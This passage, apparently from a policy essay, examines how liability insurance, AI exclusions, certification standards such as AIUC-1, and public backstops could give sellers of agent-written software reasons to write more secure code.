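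The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried. They point out that "silent" policies, which don't mention AI, already cover much AI liability, and they expect explicit cover to develop as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right that insurers will pay victims. However, silent cover gives sellers no reason to write safer code, because insurers set the premium without considering the code, so careful and careless sellers pay the same.

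### What insurers sell in late 2026

Some insurers are ending the silence by excluding AI. In January 2026, ISO, a Verisk business that writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions of them:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI.
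- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

ISO's definition of generative AI lists code as a possible output. An insurer could therefore argue that an injury caused by a faulty program "arises out of" generative AI if an agent wrote the program, even if the finished product contains no AI. The founders of the booking system would be less affected, because general liability policies usually don't cover data leaks anyway.

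Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by the middle of the year. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies include it. In July the Verisk executive who helped write the forms told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

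Cyber and technology E&O policies matter more for insecure code. Hinton describes an exclusion that Berkley filed for specialty policies. It removes cover for almost anything connected with using or developing AI. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover separately in cyber, E&O and other policies, sometimes by changing a definition instead of adding an obvious exclusion. As a result, a company with several policies can still have no cover for a loss.

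Other insurers explicitly cover AI failures. Munich Re insures developers and users of AI against failures such as poor performance and harmful content. AXA XL covers some risks for firms that build their own AI applications, including poisoned training data. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, Armilla's policies require continuing assessments of the customer's model, while Testudo's, on sale since January 2026, focus on lawsuits over generative AI. Most of this insurance covers what an AI system does when a company uses it. The booking system contains no AI, so a leak from it might not be covered even though an agent wrote the code. Coalition's addition to its cyber policies comes closer to covering such a leak, because it includes security failures related to AI.

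AIUC also published a standard for companies that deploy AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025 and revises it every quarter. To be certified, a company must have particular safeguards, and its agent must reach set scores in tests that outsiders repeat each quarter. Trout and colleagues, who disclose a conflict of interest, compare AIUC-1 with three other frameworks, including the international standard ISO 42001, and find that only AIUC-1 sets minimum test scores. They note that it is also more rigid and burdensome than the others. AIUC-1 covers the agent's behaviour, so certifying a coding agent would not certify the programs it writes.

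Insurers have written successful standards before. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Insurers came to informally require its mark, and building codes later included it. But electrical products change far more slowly than software.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a whole system for insuring AI agents, much of which doesn't exist yet.

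| Part of the system | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Policies that explicitly cover AI failures | On sale, with limits of up to $50 million |
| A standard with repeated tests of agents | In use (AIUC-1) |
| A shared database of AI incidents and claims | Proposed |
| A common schedule that turns safeguards into discounts | Proposed |
| Data on customers' AI use, direct from AI vendors | Proposed |
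| Policies with limits in the billions | Proposed, with 2030 as the target |

Data from AI vendors could be especially useful for insuring agent-written code. A vendor can see whether a customer ran a security review and which version of the agent wrote the program, so an insurer wouldn't have to rely on the founders' memory. But customers would have to let the vendor share information about their unreleased products.

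Trout and colleagues also recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying AI model, to limit correlated losses, but this could remove the cover that software sellers need. If a model habitually omits ownership checks, an insurer might call the resulting leak a model failure and refuse to pay. The seller might reply that the failure was its own because it should have reviewed the code. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it is often impossible to tell a model's failure from a seller's without good technical records.

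Insurers have begun asking about AI in general. Jeremiah Sahlberg of Tevora, a security consultancy, said in October that insurers were asking about companies' rules for AI use and their lists of AI systems (Hinton, 2026, *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*). *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) reports that insurers request records of bias tests and human oversight. These questions don't distinguish a company whose staff use a chatbot from one that sells unreviewed code. Charpentier's questions would, but they are his recommendations, and there is no public evidence that any insurer charges a different premium for agent-written code.

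### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance has existed for more than two decades, so it offers some evidence on whether insurers improve security. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore examined how insurers assess customers, prescribe controls and help after an attack, and concluded that market pressures limited how much insurers improved security. An insurer that demands an expensive audit can lose the customer to a rival that asks only for a two-page form.

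Early pricing gave customers little reward for security. In 2019 Romanosky and colleagues published a study of policies and prices that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many insurers used a flat rate, and only the more sophisticated ones took account of a customer's security practices.

Insurers became stricter after a wave of ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment. Claims on standalone US cyber policies exceeded 70% of premiums in 2020. Insurers then raised prices sharply, and many began to require multi-factor authentication. By 2022 the ratio had fallen below 50%. This is weak evidence of better security, because doubling prices while claims stayed the same would cut the ratio from 70% to 35%. The new requirements probably led some firms to adopt protections they had put off, but attackers' behaviour also changed during those years.

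Insurers can identify some risky customers from newer claims data. Coalition reported in 2024 that policyholders with a particular Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. Insurers can use such findings to set premiums or warn customers. But removing the device might not cut the risk by four-fifths, because firms that leave it exposed may be careless in other ways.

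Nearly all of this evidence concerns how firms run their computers. Cyber insurers have learned to ask about backups and logins, which are similar across companies. A coding flaw, such as a missing check on an invoice page, is specific to one product, and there is little evidence that insurers already know how to price that risk.

### Mandatory cover and public backstops

Sellers who can't cover the losses they might cause have little reason to buy insurance. Founders who can lose only $50,000 gain little from a policy that would pay $1 million to their victims. Making liability insurance compulsory, as most countries do for drivers, would change this. If the founders were liable for the whole loss and the insurer could measure their security, they would do best to spend $46,000 on security and $20,000 on the premium. They would then launch the product only if it earned more than $66,000,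 as they would under strict liability. If the insurer couldn't measure security, it would have to charge $200,000, and most small sellers would either stop selling or ignore the law.

Compulsory insurance would also have to be paired with liability, because a policy pays patients nothing if they have no legal claim. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* therefore recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications together with strict liability for some AI harms. The law would also have to set minimum terms, or sellers would buy the cheapest policy with the most exclusions.

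Workplace insurance is an encouraging precedent. American states made employers insure against workers' injuries in the early twentieth century, and Trout and colleagues report that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines also became safer in those years, so insurance explains only part of the decline. A factory is also easier to find and inspect than a two-person web startup. Requiring insurance only for products that hold sensitive data would be easier to enforce, especially if hosting platforms had to ask for proof of insurance before publishing them.

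Compulsory cover would make correlated losses a bigger problem, since insurers would have to cover many more firms that use the same tools. A public backstop, in which the government pays part of very large losses, could keep insurers in the market. The United States created one for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, when insurers withdrew cover and construction projects stalled. Trout and colleagues propose something similar for AI catastrophes, along with a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers themselves. Dattani (2026), who also works for AIUC, develops the idea of a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, arguing that developers with their own money at stake would enforce standards on one another.

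Most losses from insecure code are too small to need a backstop. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. A flaw shared by much of the world's software written by AI agents might cost more, but nobody has a good estimate. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the US government could get one cheaply by making insurers work out what severe AI risks would cost them, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

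A free government backstop would weaken the incentives that insurance is supposed to create. In the example with one bad year in 20, suppose the government paid all losses above $500 million. It would pay about $1.06 billion in the bad year, which averages $5,300 per firm per year over the 20 years. Competition could then lower the premium from $20,000 to about $14,700. The premium would fall because it no longer included the cost of those losses, which strike many firms at once, so sellers and insurers would have less reason to avoid depending on the same models and components. The government could restore that incentive by charging insurers for the backstop, and charging more to those whose customers rely heavily on the same tools.
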